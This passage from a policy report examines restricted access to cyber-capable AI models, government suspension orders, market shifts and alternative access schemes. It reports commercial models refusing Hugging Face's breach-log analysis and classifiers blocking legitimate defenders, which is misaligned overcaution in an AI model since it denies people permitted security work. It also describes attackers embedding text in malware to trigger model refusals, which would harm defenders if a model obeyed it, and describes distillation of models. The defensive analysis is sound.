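There is no public evidence that either developer has rejected a company because it was a competitor. OpenAI gave some of its first credits to Semgrep and Socket, which both sell tools for finding insecure code. Developers also lose sales when they turn customers away, and other developers are ready to take those customers. While Anthropic was denying EU regulators access, OpenAI offered them its latest model, and the French company Mistral was reportedly discussing a cyber model with European banks, according to Semafor.

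Still, a developer can restrict access without losing money. Axios pointed out that selective access lets both companies limit dangerous skills to approved users and charge those users for them, when both were considering stock market listings. An outsider can't tell from a refusal letter whether the developer was protecting the public or its own product.

### Jaya Baloo's case against gating

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief at AISLE, gives one of the fuller arguments against these limits in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. AISLE sells a competing system that it says runs on widely available models, so tighter limits on those models would hurt its business.

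She starts with the best case for gating, or restricting access to capable models. A strong model makes years of expertise available to anyone. Elite state hackers already have that expertise, so the worry is the larger number of people who don't. Controls won't stop a determined adversary, but they can make attacks harder, slow the spread of new techniques and gain time.

Baloo thinks this case fails in practice because security teams use the same skills as attackers. A team with a hundred known flaws and time to fix ten has to know which ones an intruder could exploit, which requires understanding the attack. Controls also affect the two sides unequally, because defenders are short of people and have to go through budgets and procurement, while attackers can use whatever works. She believes policymakers wrongly assume that both sides start from roughly the same position.

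The gap between rich and poor defenders also matters to her. A large bank that loses access to a model can assign more staff, but a small company or public body may have been relying on the model for work it can't hire anyone to do. Because small teams maintain much of the software that others use, weaker tools for them could make large organisations less safe too.

She would ask whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers, and she cites the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process as a model. Under that process, officials who learn of an unknown flaw decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. The comparison supports weighing both sides, but it doesn't favour openness as much as she suggests, because officials sometimes keep flaws secret. They also judge one flaw at a time, whereas a developer releasing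 a model has to judge millions of future requests.

Baloo gives no figures for how much gating slows either side. Her argument is strongest for log analysis, patching and incident response, where a block hinders defenders a lot and does little to protect them. It is weaker for browser exploits, because open-weight models couldn't yet write the most serious ones in the summer's tests, so limiting closed models did keep some capability from attackers.

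The developers answer that access widens as safeguards improve. Their record partly supports this. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, by October individuals could apply for Mythos, and Anthropic reports far fewer blocks on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1.

But wider access to one model does not necessarily bring its users closer to the frontier. By the time independent researchers could apply for Mythos, OpenAI had already released Astra and reserved its strongest cyber functions for a small group. OpenAI also stopped taking individual applications for Daybreak Red, which it had accepted in August. A defender who always gets the previous model is better off than one who gets nothing, but still faces any attacker who has obtained the new one.

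### Do sudden government orders make buyers doubt supply?

Unlike developers' schemes, which have application forms, the June order arrived as an unpublished letter. Within hours, Anthropic had cut off customers in every country. Three separate claims about the order's effects often appear together: that it made buyers distrust American suppliers, that it pushed developers to weaken their products, and that it sent customers to Chinese models.

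There is plenty of evidence that the suspension worried buyers and governments. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria. Japan was already suggesting that it might turn to OpenAI, though OpenAI is also an American supplier. The French AI and Digital Council called the suspension the arrival of a "kill switch" that people had often warned about in the preceding months.

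At the G7 summit in June, Macron told President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if America "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", its own AI companies would suffer too. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports this warning and explains why buyers might expect further surprises. In April 2025 the Commerce Department used a private letter to require licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the government reversed its position three months later.

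In January 2025 the US government also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the parameters of advanced closed models. The Commerce Department announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but as of July 2026 the text was still in the federal regulations, so the department could start enforcing it without warning or a new rule.

Some organisations have started to plan for losing access to a model. The Commission wants its guidance on access to include measures for when a developer or foreign government withdraws a model, and it will look into buying access jointly. The guidance will place no new obligations on developers, and Bertuzzi (2026) judged that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and negotiation. The National Law Review article *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal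 tool that called the two models and consider rerouting it.

These statements and plans don't show that anyone bought less. There seems to be no public survey of buyers' confidence before and after the order, and no well-known case of a customer cancelling a contract over it. The customer that sued in June wanted its access back. According to the unsigned blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), the research firm Forrester thought the direct loss was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few companies had built it into their systems.

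### Have developers weakened useful functions?

The one clear case is the stricter classifier that Fable 5 had when it returned in July. It is hard to believe that Anthropic would have accepted the classifier's extra false alarms in ordinary coding without the order.

RUSI argues that a single company might agree too easily to requests from Washington, because the industry has no common standard for access and each developer negotiates alone. A company that the Pentagon has already labelled a supply chain risk has little power to refuse even a voluntary request. It also has an incentive to agree, since a good relationship can lead to government contracts.

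Beyond that case the evidence is weak. The extra refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may only reflect its greater capability, and Anthropic seems to have loosened its own filter since July. Sales figures are also inconclusive. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens its customers bought from Anthropic. Ramp's economist attributed the low share to Fable 5's price, about twice Sol's, and didn't mention the filters.

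### Did customers move to Chinese models?

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* used them to argue that the order cost Anthropic customers and that the winner was Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, which also trades as Z.ai. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. This table gives shares of OpenRouter's traffic. It combines OpenAI with Google, and it also combines four other Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent):

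| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The blog compares late June with the week of Fable 5's launch, when interest in Anthropic was unusually high. Anthropic's share in late June was only 1.5 points lower than in the week before the launch. OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about a third over the same period, so Anthropic's traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion tokens a week.

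Zhipu also seems to have taken most of its new traffic from other Chinese developers, since the five Chinese companies, including Zhipu, together had 66.8% of the traffic before the order and 65.8% at the end of June. The zeros in Zhipu's row can't be right, because the blog's daily figures show an older GLM model with about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total.

The move to Chinese models began well before June. *The Undercut* (aicentral) cites CNBC's finding that Chinese models had handled over 30% of business traffic on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, peaking at 46% in June. By mid-July they accounted for a record 58% of the tokens American firms used there, according to Fortune (2026). If those two figures measure the same thing, the trend sped up after the order. But GLM-5.2 also came out in that period, and both articles attribute the shift to price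 and performance.

Token counts also exaggerate how much business has moved to Chinese models, because those models are much cheaper. The Undercut gives a price of $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, a company that sent 60% of its input tokens to DeepSeek and 40% to OpenAI would pay DeepSeek about 4% of its input spending.

Ramp's figures are a better guide to how many businesses have changed supplier. The share of AI-buying firms that paid for platforms offering open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Anthropic's share grew more than any other developer's that month, the first after the order ended, and reached 43.5% of businesses, according to Nolan. This is strong evidence that American customers did not leave in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about foreign customers, who had the most reason to leave.

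Some well-known firms have replaced closed American models. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, but its technology chief cited cost and specialisation. None of these data sets separates security teams from other users. The best example of a defender switching is still Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 during its July breach because of developers' filters, not a government order.

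Zhipu's share price is the most quoted evidence and probably the weakest. The shares closed up 32.8% on the Monday after Washington's order, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026), but nobody can say how much of that day's rise the order caused. Zhipu used the shutdown in its marketing, and some investors may have expected it to benefit. But the company had also just released its best model, and Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) attributes the wider rally in Chinese AI shares to Beijing's policies.

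### Could restriction cost America its lead?

A country can lead in AI by having the best models or by supplying the models that other countries use. An 18-day shutdown of two models was too short to have much effect on the quality of American research. The stronger worry is that allies will build their security on something other than American models, in which case American companies would lose revenue and Washington would lose influence.

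RUSI expects the order to strengthen existing efforts to build national models, such as Latin America's Latam-GPT and a proposed British model backed by defence companies including BAE Systems. However, lawyers writing in National Law Review say independence is hard to achieve because America and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier development, and many national models are built on American or Chinese ones. Singapore's SEA-LION, for example, now runs on China's Qwen. A government that wants to depend less on Washington may therefore come to depend on Chinese technology.

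Chinese models also have risks. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* warns that companies using Zhipu's cloud service would expose their data to China's intelligence law. A customer can avoid this by running the model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did. Customers can hardly do the same with Fable, which stays under Anthropic's control wherever they are.

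Supporters of restriction can also argue that it protects American leadership in AI. If criminals used an American model to shut down hospitals in several countries, foreign governments might ban it, and Congress might pass much harsher rules than developers face now. Customers could lose more trust from one such attack than from three weeks without Fable. No public case has tested this argument. It justifies a particular order only if the order makes such an attack less likely, and an order would not affect attackers who already have an equivalent tool.

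Controls may also slow copying. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and a laboratory can't do that without access to the other model. Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3's poor results on serious exploits suggest that Amodei may still have been right about those skills.

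The June order was badly suited to stopping distillation. Even before June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its models in China, so a Chinese laboratory that wanted answers from Fable had to use an intermediary or a false identity. Blocking every bank and hospital abroad as well would close some of those routes, but it would do great harm. Checks on accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of questions would be a more direct defence.

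Earlier export controls on computer chips slowed China at first and gave it a reason to build replacements. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that the controls had kept Chinese developers off the cutting edge, but that China now had its own chips and software. A limit on hosted models could have the same effects, probably faster, because adopting a good open-weight model is much easier than building a new chip industry.

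### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Baloo, like Katie Moussouris, compares limits on AI models with America's old export controls on strong encryption. Software companies could sell strong encryption in the United States, but products they sold abroad usually had to use short keys.

An encryption key is a secret number, and an attacker can always try every possible value. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values. The export version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values, while the domestic version used 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit session in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. Many Americans also used the export version, because downloading the domestic one required proof of eligibility.

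The US government dropped most of these limits in 2000, but the weak encryption options stayed in the software. When a browser connects to a secure website, it first agrees with the server on an encryption method. Servers continued to accept export-grade methods so that old browsers would still work, and few administrators had any reason to switch them off.

In March 2015, researchers from France's INRIA institute, Microsoft and other organisations published an attack called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a browser and a website, for example on a café's wireless network, changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the old export rules had allowed for encryption. Browsers should have rejected a key they hadn't requested, but a bug made several popular ones accept it.

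The attacker then had to split the 512-bit number into its two prime factors, which took about seven and a half hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same temporary key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who had factored the number once could read and alter later connections. At the time of the announcement, more than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade requests.

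Logjam followed in May and used a similar trick on Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a secret over an open line. This time the browser didn't need a bug, because the server's signed reply didn't show which strength it had chosen. Over 80% of the vulnerable servers shared one 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

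The encryption rules were similar to restrictions on a hosted AI model. Both applied to a product that ordinary businesses needed for their own protection, and both gave most users a weaker version because it was hard to check who was entitled to the strong one. Foreign competitors could also offer what American companies couldn't, and fear of losing sales to them was one reason the software industry fought the encryption rules.

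The long survival of weak ciphers is a less apt comparison for AI restrictions. Export-grade encryption lasted fifteen years because it was installed on millions of machines that nobody updated. Anthropic can change Fable for all its users in a day, so no weakened copy remains in use after a restriction ends. A restriction could still do lasting damage, because software that a company releases without a good audit may keep its flaws for decades, but that damage would be much harder to trace to the restriction.

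The government's case is also better now than it was then. Strong encryption can hide a criminal's messages, but it can't break into a computer as a frontier model can. Any competent programmer abroad could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but building a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Controls therefore have a better chance of keeping a frontier model from someone, at least until an equivalent open-weight model appears.

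### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Baloo also mentions the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that need export licences. Each country then writes its own rules. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

The definition of intrusion software included ordinary exploits, since it covered any software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't require a licence for the software itself, which would have applied to spyware on a victim's own phone when he crossed a border.

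"Technology" includes technical information, which caused most of the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Boston found the missing caption check in the photo viewer and wrote an exploit to prove the flaw was serious. Her explanation to the maintainer in Berlin could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and she might have needed a licence to send it. Every user of the program would have remained exposed while she waited for the licence.

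When the US government proposed its version of the rule in 2015, so many security companies and researchers objected that it withdrew the proposal and went back to negotiate. There was already some practical harm, as Hewlett-Packard had dropped its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. The contest paid researchers for unknown flaws so that manufacturers could fix them.

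The members amended the text in December 2017, with Moussouris advising the American delegation. They exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording on software that operates or communicates with intrusion software to command and control. Ordinary updates that a system's owner has authorised were excluded. The changes had taken four years, and the United States didn't put its own version into effect until 2022.

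Controls on AI models have the same basic problem, because a rule about what software does can't separate a spyware company from a researcher with a bug report. The Fable classifier that blocked Hugging Face's incident responders made a mistake much like the one in the 2013 text. The US government corrected itself faster in 2026, lifting the June order in less than three weeks, partly because it had only one company to deal with and didn't need forty governments to agree.

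A company that hosts a model has more information and more ways to intervene than an export licensing office. Anthropic can see each request, loosen its filter for one customer and close the account of a user who starts attacking strangers, while a licensing office usually sees only an application made in advance. But the 2017 exemption for disclosure applies only when the information goes to the people responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating its repair. Anthropic can see who asks for an exploit, but it usually can't see whom the user sends it to.

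## What other arrangements have been proposed?

Under current access schemes, the developer decides who gets a model, and the customer has to work out what to do with it. Researchers, officials and companies have proposed changing one or both of these, and some critics would drop prior approval altogether.

### Matching access to the model and the user

The idea of differential access is older than the models that made it urgent. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, write that they coined the term in a report of May 2025, which came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It means shaping access to AI cyber skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Under the 2025 plan, a developer would choose between three approaches:

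- Promote access: the developer opens the model to everyone, and may also pay for important defenders to use it. This suits weaker models, and stronger ones that are no better than what people can already download.
- Manage access: the developer sorts users into tiers. A maker of operating systems might get the model with almost no safeguards. An independent researcher could get a proof-of-concept exploit for the photo viewer with the missing caption check, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named company with it. Everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards.
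- Deny by default: only a few carefully chosen defenders get the model. This is for skills that would, for example, give a criminal gang the abilities of a state.

The choice depends first on the model's skill, on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (the hackers of a well-funded state). The developer tests different kinds of work separately and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 on one kind and 5 on another counts as a 5. Safeguards can lower the score of a public version, which makes this rule less crude than it would be if the developer could only release or withhold the whole model. Anthropic later took roughly this approach when it split one model into Fable and Mythos.

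The developer then favours defenders who can use the model well, keep it secure and protect many other people by using it. These criteria often conflict. A county hospital matters greatly to its patients but may have two security staff, so it would rank low for access to a powerful model. Under the plan, the companies that supply its software and security tools would pass on the benefits of the model, which works only if those companies find small hospitals worth serving.

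The 2025 plan also describes a testing service, in which a government or developer would keep the model to itself, attack a client's systems on request and hand over the findings. The client never uses the model directly, so there is no vetted account to steal. The operator could also check the owner's written permission before each job, which a developer can't easily do when customers run the model themselves. But one operator could serve only a limited number of clients, and it would hold a record of all their weak points. The service also wouldn't help someone who needs to analyse an intrusion immediately.

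### Using a head start before it runs out

By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon thought the developers had adopted only half of their idea. They wrote that keeping a model from attackers gains time, as lockdowns did in the Covid-19 pandemic, but that somebody has to use that time for the equivalent of vaccination. They pointed to China, which kept the virus under control for two years without vaccinating enough of its elderly, then had a wave of deaths when it reopened.

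Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines quickly. It would start with triage, because nobody can secure everything at once. Officials could begin with companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers, or with services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water and electricity. They would also consider recovery times, since a damaged water plant may be out for days while a well-protected power grid can be back in hours. Shared components matter too, as when attackers recently slipped password-stealing code into LiteLLM, a free package that many AI agent tools use, and so reached everyone who installed it.

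The next job, which the essay calls translation, is to turn a general model into a tool that a water company can safely use. National laboratories would supply digital twins (working software copies of control systems) so engineers could try new tools without stopping a real pump. The essay's example of public funding is UPGRADE, a programme at the US health research agency ARPA-H that is spending more than $40 million to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give vendors a reason to build for customers they now ignore.

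For the last task, distribution, Ee and Kraprayoon propose funding engineers to work inside hospitals, utilities and ports, and they mention a national service programme to train more. They suggest that banks and pension funds could help pay, because they would lose money if attacks on shared software disrupted markets.

This plan addresses the shortage of people to repair what the models find, which already limits audits. Its main weakness is that it is unlikely to reach most hospitals before attackers have something like the first Mythos, because it starts with trials on digital twins and, according to the essay, training skilled staff could take years. Ee and Kraprayoon put the lag of open-weight models at about eight months, and AISI later estimated four to seven. The programme might reach most hospitals in time for a later jump in capability, which it also aims to prepare for. The essay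 claims that even a modest rise in cybercrime would cost many times more than the programme, which is plausible but unsupported because the essay gives no budget.

In the memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want the US government to negotiate access to cheap models as well as the best ones for agencies and infrastructure operators. Including cheap models fits the audit results, in which ordinary models did well enough on much everyday work. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also point out that Glasswing doesn't cover software the government wrote for itself, which nobody else can repair.

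On 27 August OpenAI published an open letter with some of the same aims, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its requests differ by audience:

- Every organisation should give security the urgency of a live incident, ahead of everything except critical operations. It should use cheaper models for broad coverage and save frontier models for the hardest problems.
- Security companies should test their defences continuously against frontier models and help infrastructure operators install tools and check repairs.
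- Governments should fund defence for essential services, expand trusted access programmes faster and "impose costs on attackers".
- AI companies should provide responsible access, significant funding, training and hands-on help.

The letter sets no sums or deadlines, and no one is responsible for checking compliance. OpenAI sells cyber-capable AI, so it has an interest in the main request, which is to get that AI to defenders. The letter also includes a request for governments to speed up trusted access, but OpenAI itself decides who gets into its programme.

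Such a call is hardest to act on in industrial systems. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt had already noted that hospitals and utilities need their systems running all day, and that patching every flaw in them is disruptive and often unnecessary. If a water company learns of a serious flaw in the controller that runs its pumps, the manufacturer may take months to test a fix, and installing it may mean stopping the pumps. The open letter calls for "compensating controls" where a patch would interrupt an essential service. The company could, for example, put the controller behind a firewall that accepts commands from only one workstation. This can take an afternoon instead of a year, but the flaw remains, and an intruder who takes over that workstation can still use it. The objection that industrial repair is too slow is therefore right about patches, but it is weaker against the letter as a whole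 because compensating controls can be installed sooner.

### Should the rules for access be public?

Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, object more to AI companies setting limits on access by themselves than to the limits. They argue that no developer knows all the equipment that phone networks, power stations and banks depend on, so a private list of partners will leave gaps. Firms left off the list can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or connections. Their alternative, Responsible Advanced Access, borrows from the way researchers report security flaws.

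In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds the missing caption check tells the photo viewer's maintainer privately. They agree on a date, and the finder publishes the details only after the maintainer releases a repair. Before such rules existed, some researchers posted flaws without warning, and some vendors denied the flaws or treated the finders as criminals. The system grew out of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University set up in the late 1980s, and later became an international standard.

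The Comcast group wants public answers to five questions about access to models:

1. Who is eligible?
2. What must participants do in return, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn?
3. In what order does access widen, so that maintainers can keep up with the findings?
4. Who brings developers, infrastructure operators and officials together?
5. Who defines misuse and enforces the rules?

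They don't want a licensing regime and think American law already provides enough authority. For the fourth question, they suggest several existing bodies without choosing one. The first they name is a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, where one of the four has led a working group. Comcast would also probably qualify for early access under a rule that favours organisations whose failure would harm the public.

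The analogy with vulnerability disclosure works well for openness. Disclosure policies make the process public without revealing the flaws, and a developer can likewise publish its access criteria without giving away the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with many of theirs. The analogy works less well for how the process ends. A disclosure concerns one flaw and normally ends with a patch, but no patch can remove a dangerous skill from every model in the world. A researcher whom a vendor ignores can also threaten to publish the flaw, while a hospital that a developer turns away can make no similar threat. A fair access system would therefore need an appeal process or a fixed date for wider release, and the proposal includes neither.

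RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* has more detailed advice on keeping models secure when they are shared with outside evaluators, who test them for danger before or after release. It sorts evaluators' access into black-box (usually just sending requests and reading answers), white-box (seeing inside the model, including its parameters) and grey-box (something in between). It then uses a matrix to compare each kind of access with threats such as theft or tampering. The controls include giving evaluators only the access a task needs, sharing as little data as possible and ending access on a set date.

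Only part of this framework applies to working defenders. Time limits would suit a penetration tester, whose contract has a start and an end. A developer could loosen the model's safeguards until the contract ends, and a stolen account would be of little use after that. But the three access levels are based on how much of the model a person can see, while defenders mostly need the model to do more for them. The framework also mainly protects the model, but a defender with looser safeguards could harm someone else's network without stealing anything.

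Under the US executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies use a classified test to measure models' cyber skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners with officials. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

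By early August, officials had presented the details to a small group of companies and decided not to publish them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public didn't know which models the scheme covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. One reason to keep the test itself secret is that developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners, and a utility that doesn't know those rules can't prepare to meet them. The June open letter about Fable 5 had asked for this kind of transparency.

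*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, complained that the 30-day window normalizes advance notice from laboratories to the government but not to defenders. This is a little harsh, because the order also provides for the trusted partners. It separately tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Still, defenders come after the government, and they lose up to a month of their head start unless the developer would have spent those 30 days on its own tests anyway.

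### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

The June order also created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which the government launched in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Pentagon. It is meant to handle the large number of flaws that people with access to the models report, and to stop several teams from scanning the same code. It does not give anyone access to a model.

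Under Gold Eagle, a White House cybersecurity initiative, a company that finds a flaw can report it through VINCE, a system run by CERT/CC. Software then removes duplicates, looks for signs that each flaw is real and ranks the remaining reports. CERT/CC's analysts pass the important cases to whoever maintains the software. CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements private work, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* points out that taking part is voluntary and that Gold Eagle can't force anyone to fix a flaw.

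Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, set out her doubts soon after the launch in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*. She thinks the gap in coordination is real, and that the clearinghouse could be valuable if the government funds and runs it well. But finding bugs was never the bottleneck, she writes, and a disclosure scheme without people to process the reports is like "an organism without a digestive system". She makes several more specific points:

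- Gold Eagle can stop its own participants from duplicating work, but researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like and writing to maintainers directly.
- A central office can't give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency the same order of repairs and be right for all of them.
- A database of unpatched flaws is a very attractive target for hackers.
- Three private schemes that started at about the same time already overlap with it: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat.

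Her company sells advice on these processes, but others share some of her concerns. She told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. Alex Stamos told the same outlet that the government did not need to step in and should restaff CISA, which Congress had already given the task. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, was more positive. He thought worries about false reports were out of date because users of Mythos and similar models had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. He saw the government's useful role as telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

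Anthropic's figures partly support both Lorenc and Moussouris. Most of the checked findings were real, but maintainers often disagreed with the model about their severity. Ranking findings by severity is therefore the harder job, and Moussouris thinks a central body will do it badly.

There is little public evidence of results. In July, the White House said in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws. On 28 October, Jay Gazlay, who was leading CISA's vulnerability work, said it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. No agency seems to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has helped to fix. Moussouris had urged the government to record repair rates and patching times from before the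 launch, because the clearinghouse's effect cannot be measured without them.

Gazlay also said that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", and that agencies should concentrate on systems facing the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. That is sensible for a team that can fix only ten flaws out of a hundred. But he said his own staff had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let them run their own code. Agencies may therefore need to reassess the flaws they have ignored when better models come out.

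Lightwell, one of the private schemes, had found and fixed over 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular Java libraries by October, according to IBM and Red Hat's own count (FOSS Force, *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities*, 2026). It also writes fixes for the old versions that customers run, so they don't have to upgrade a working system. Red Hat says it sends applicable fixes back to the open-source projects. But Lightwell is a commercial product, so the software its paying customers use will tend to get attention first.

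### Open access with logs and penalties

Another option is to give anyone access to a strong model, record how they use it and punish misuse afterwards. Societies handle many dual-use goods this way, including cars and kitchen knives. A tester wouldn't have to wait for approval or show that her firm was a year old. The developer would keep logs, look for signs of an attack, close suspicious accounts and give evidence to the police.

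The main argument for it, made in R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, is that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed for as long as they lack the most powerful tools, while attackers carry on whatever America does about public access. R Street, a free-market think tank, doesn't explain how logging would work, and nobody seems to have published a full plan for it.

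Parts of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic stores Fable users' requests for 30 days. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes once inside. It relies on existing laws against computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud, so the penalties wouldn't need new legislation.

Penalties work best on people whom the police can reach. They might deter a teenager in Ohio, but foreign intelligence officers and ransomware gangs protected by their governments have little to fear from an American court. Such attackers could also sign up under stolen identities. Logs also tend to help late. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts only after the attackers had got into several organisations.

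That delay matters more for some tasks than for others. If a user misuses log analysis or code review, the harm is usually small, and the developer can act afterwards. An exploit for a flaw in every copy of a browser could do great damage before anyone read the log. Logging in place of vetting therefore makes most sense for the work that Anthropic now puts in its lowest tier, where a developer needs to know little about the user in advance. The logs would also attract thieves, as Moussouris fears Gold Eagle's database will.

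### Defenders running their own models

A defender can also avoid asking anyone's permission by downloading an open-weight model. Hugging Face did this in July when commercial models refused to analyse the logs from a break-in at the company. The model's maker can't then withdraw it, change its filter or keep a copy of a client's code. Because the model is already public, a security team's use of it doesn't directly increase the risk of misuse.

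Attackers have given defenders another reason to keep such a model ready. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that some attackers now put text in their malware that is meant to trigger refusals from commercial models. An analyst who gives the file to a filtered model gets a refusal instead of an analysis. WWT, which sells technology services, recommends that companies apply to the developers' access programmes and decide in advance how to keep working when a model refuses.

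Open-weight models lag on serious exploits, so a red team that relied on one might underestimate what a better-equipped attacker could do. The largest are also hard to run. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters took up only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. A hospital can rent such machines, but then its data would again leave its premises. Smaller models are cheaper and may be good enough for reading logs.

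Someone also has to install the model, connect it to the security tools and test it on old cases before an emergency. Small organisations would probably have to get an open-weight model through a security provider, which could spread the cost of the hardware across many clients.

### How the proposals compare

The entries for speed and misuse are rough judgements, because most of these arrangements have not yet run in practice.

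| Proposal | Who decides | Reach | Speed | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential access | The developer | From a few defenders to everyone, depending on the model | Fast, as a developer can act alone | High when strict, low when open |
| Warp Speed for cyber defence | Government, with industry | Hospitals, utilities and shared software | Slow, as tools and staff take time | High, as most users get finished tools |
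| Responsible Advanced Access | A public-private body yet to be chosen | Mainly organisations whose failure would harm many people | Slow to set up | Fairly high, if someone enforces the rules |
| RUSI's access framework | Developers and evaluators, under shared standards | A small number of outside testers | Moderate | High |
| Early access under the June order | The NSA director, then officials and developers together | Government first, then trusted partners | Up to 30 days of government access first | High, but developers may decline to take part |
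| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies rank flaws, and software owners decide on repairs | Organisations that choose to take part | Unproven | Gives out no models, but its store of flaws is a target |
| August open letter | Each organisation for itself | Everyone, in principle | No deadlines | Depends on how each developer grants access |
| Open access with logs and penalties | The developer and the courts, after the event | Anyone with an account | Immediate | Low against foreign states and protected gangs |
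| Defenders' own open-weight models | The defender | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Immediate once installed | None, but attackers can already download the same models |

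## When does restricting a model help defenders on balance?

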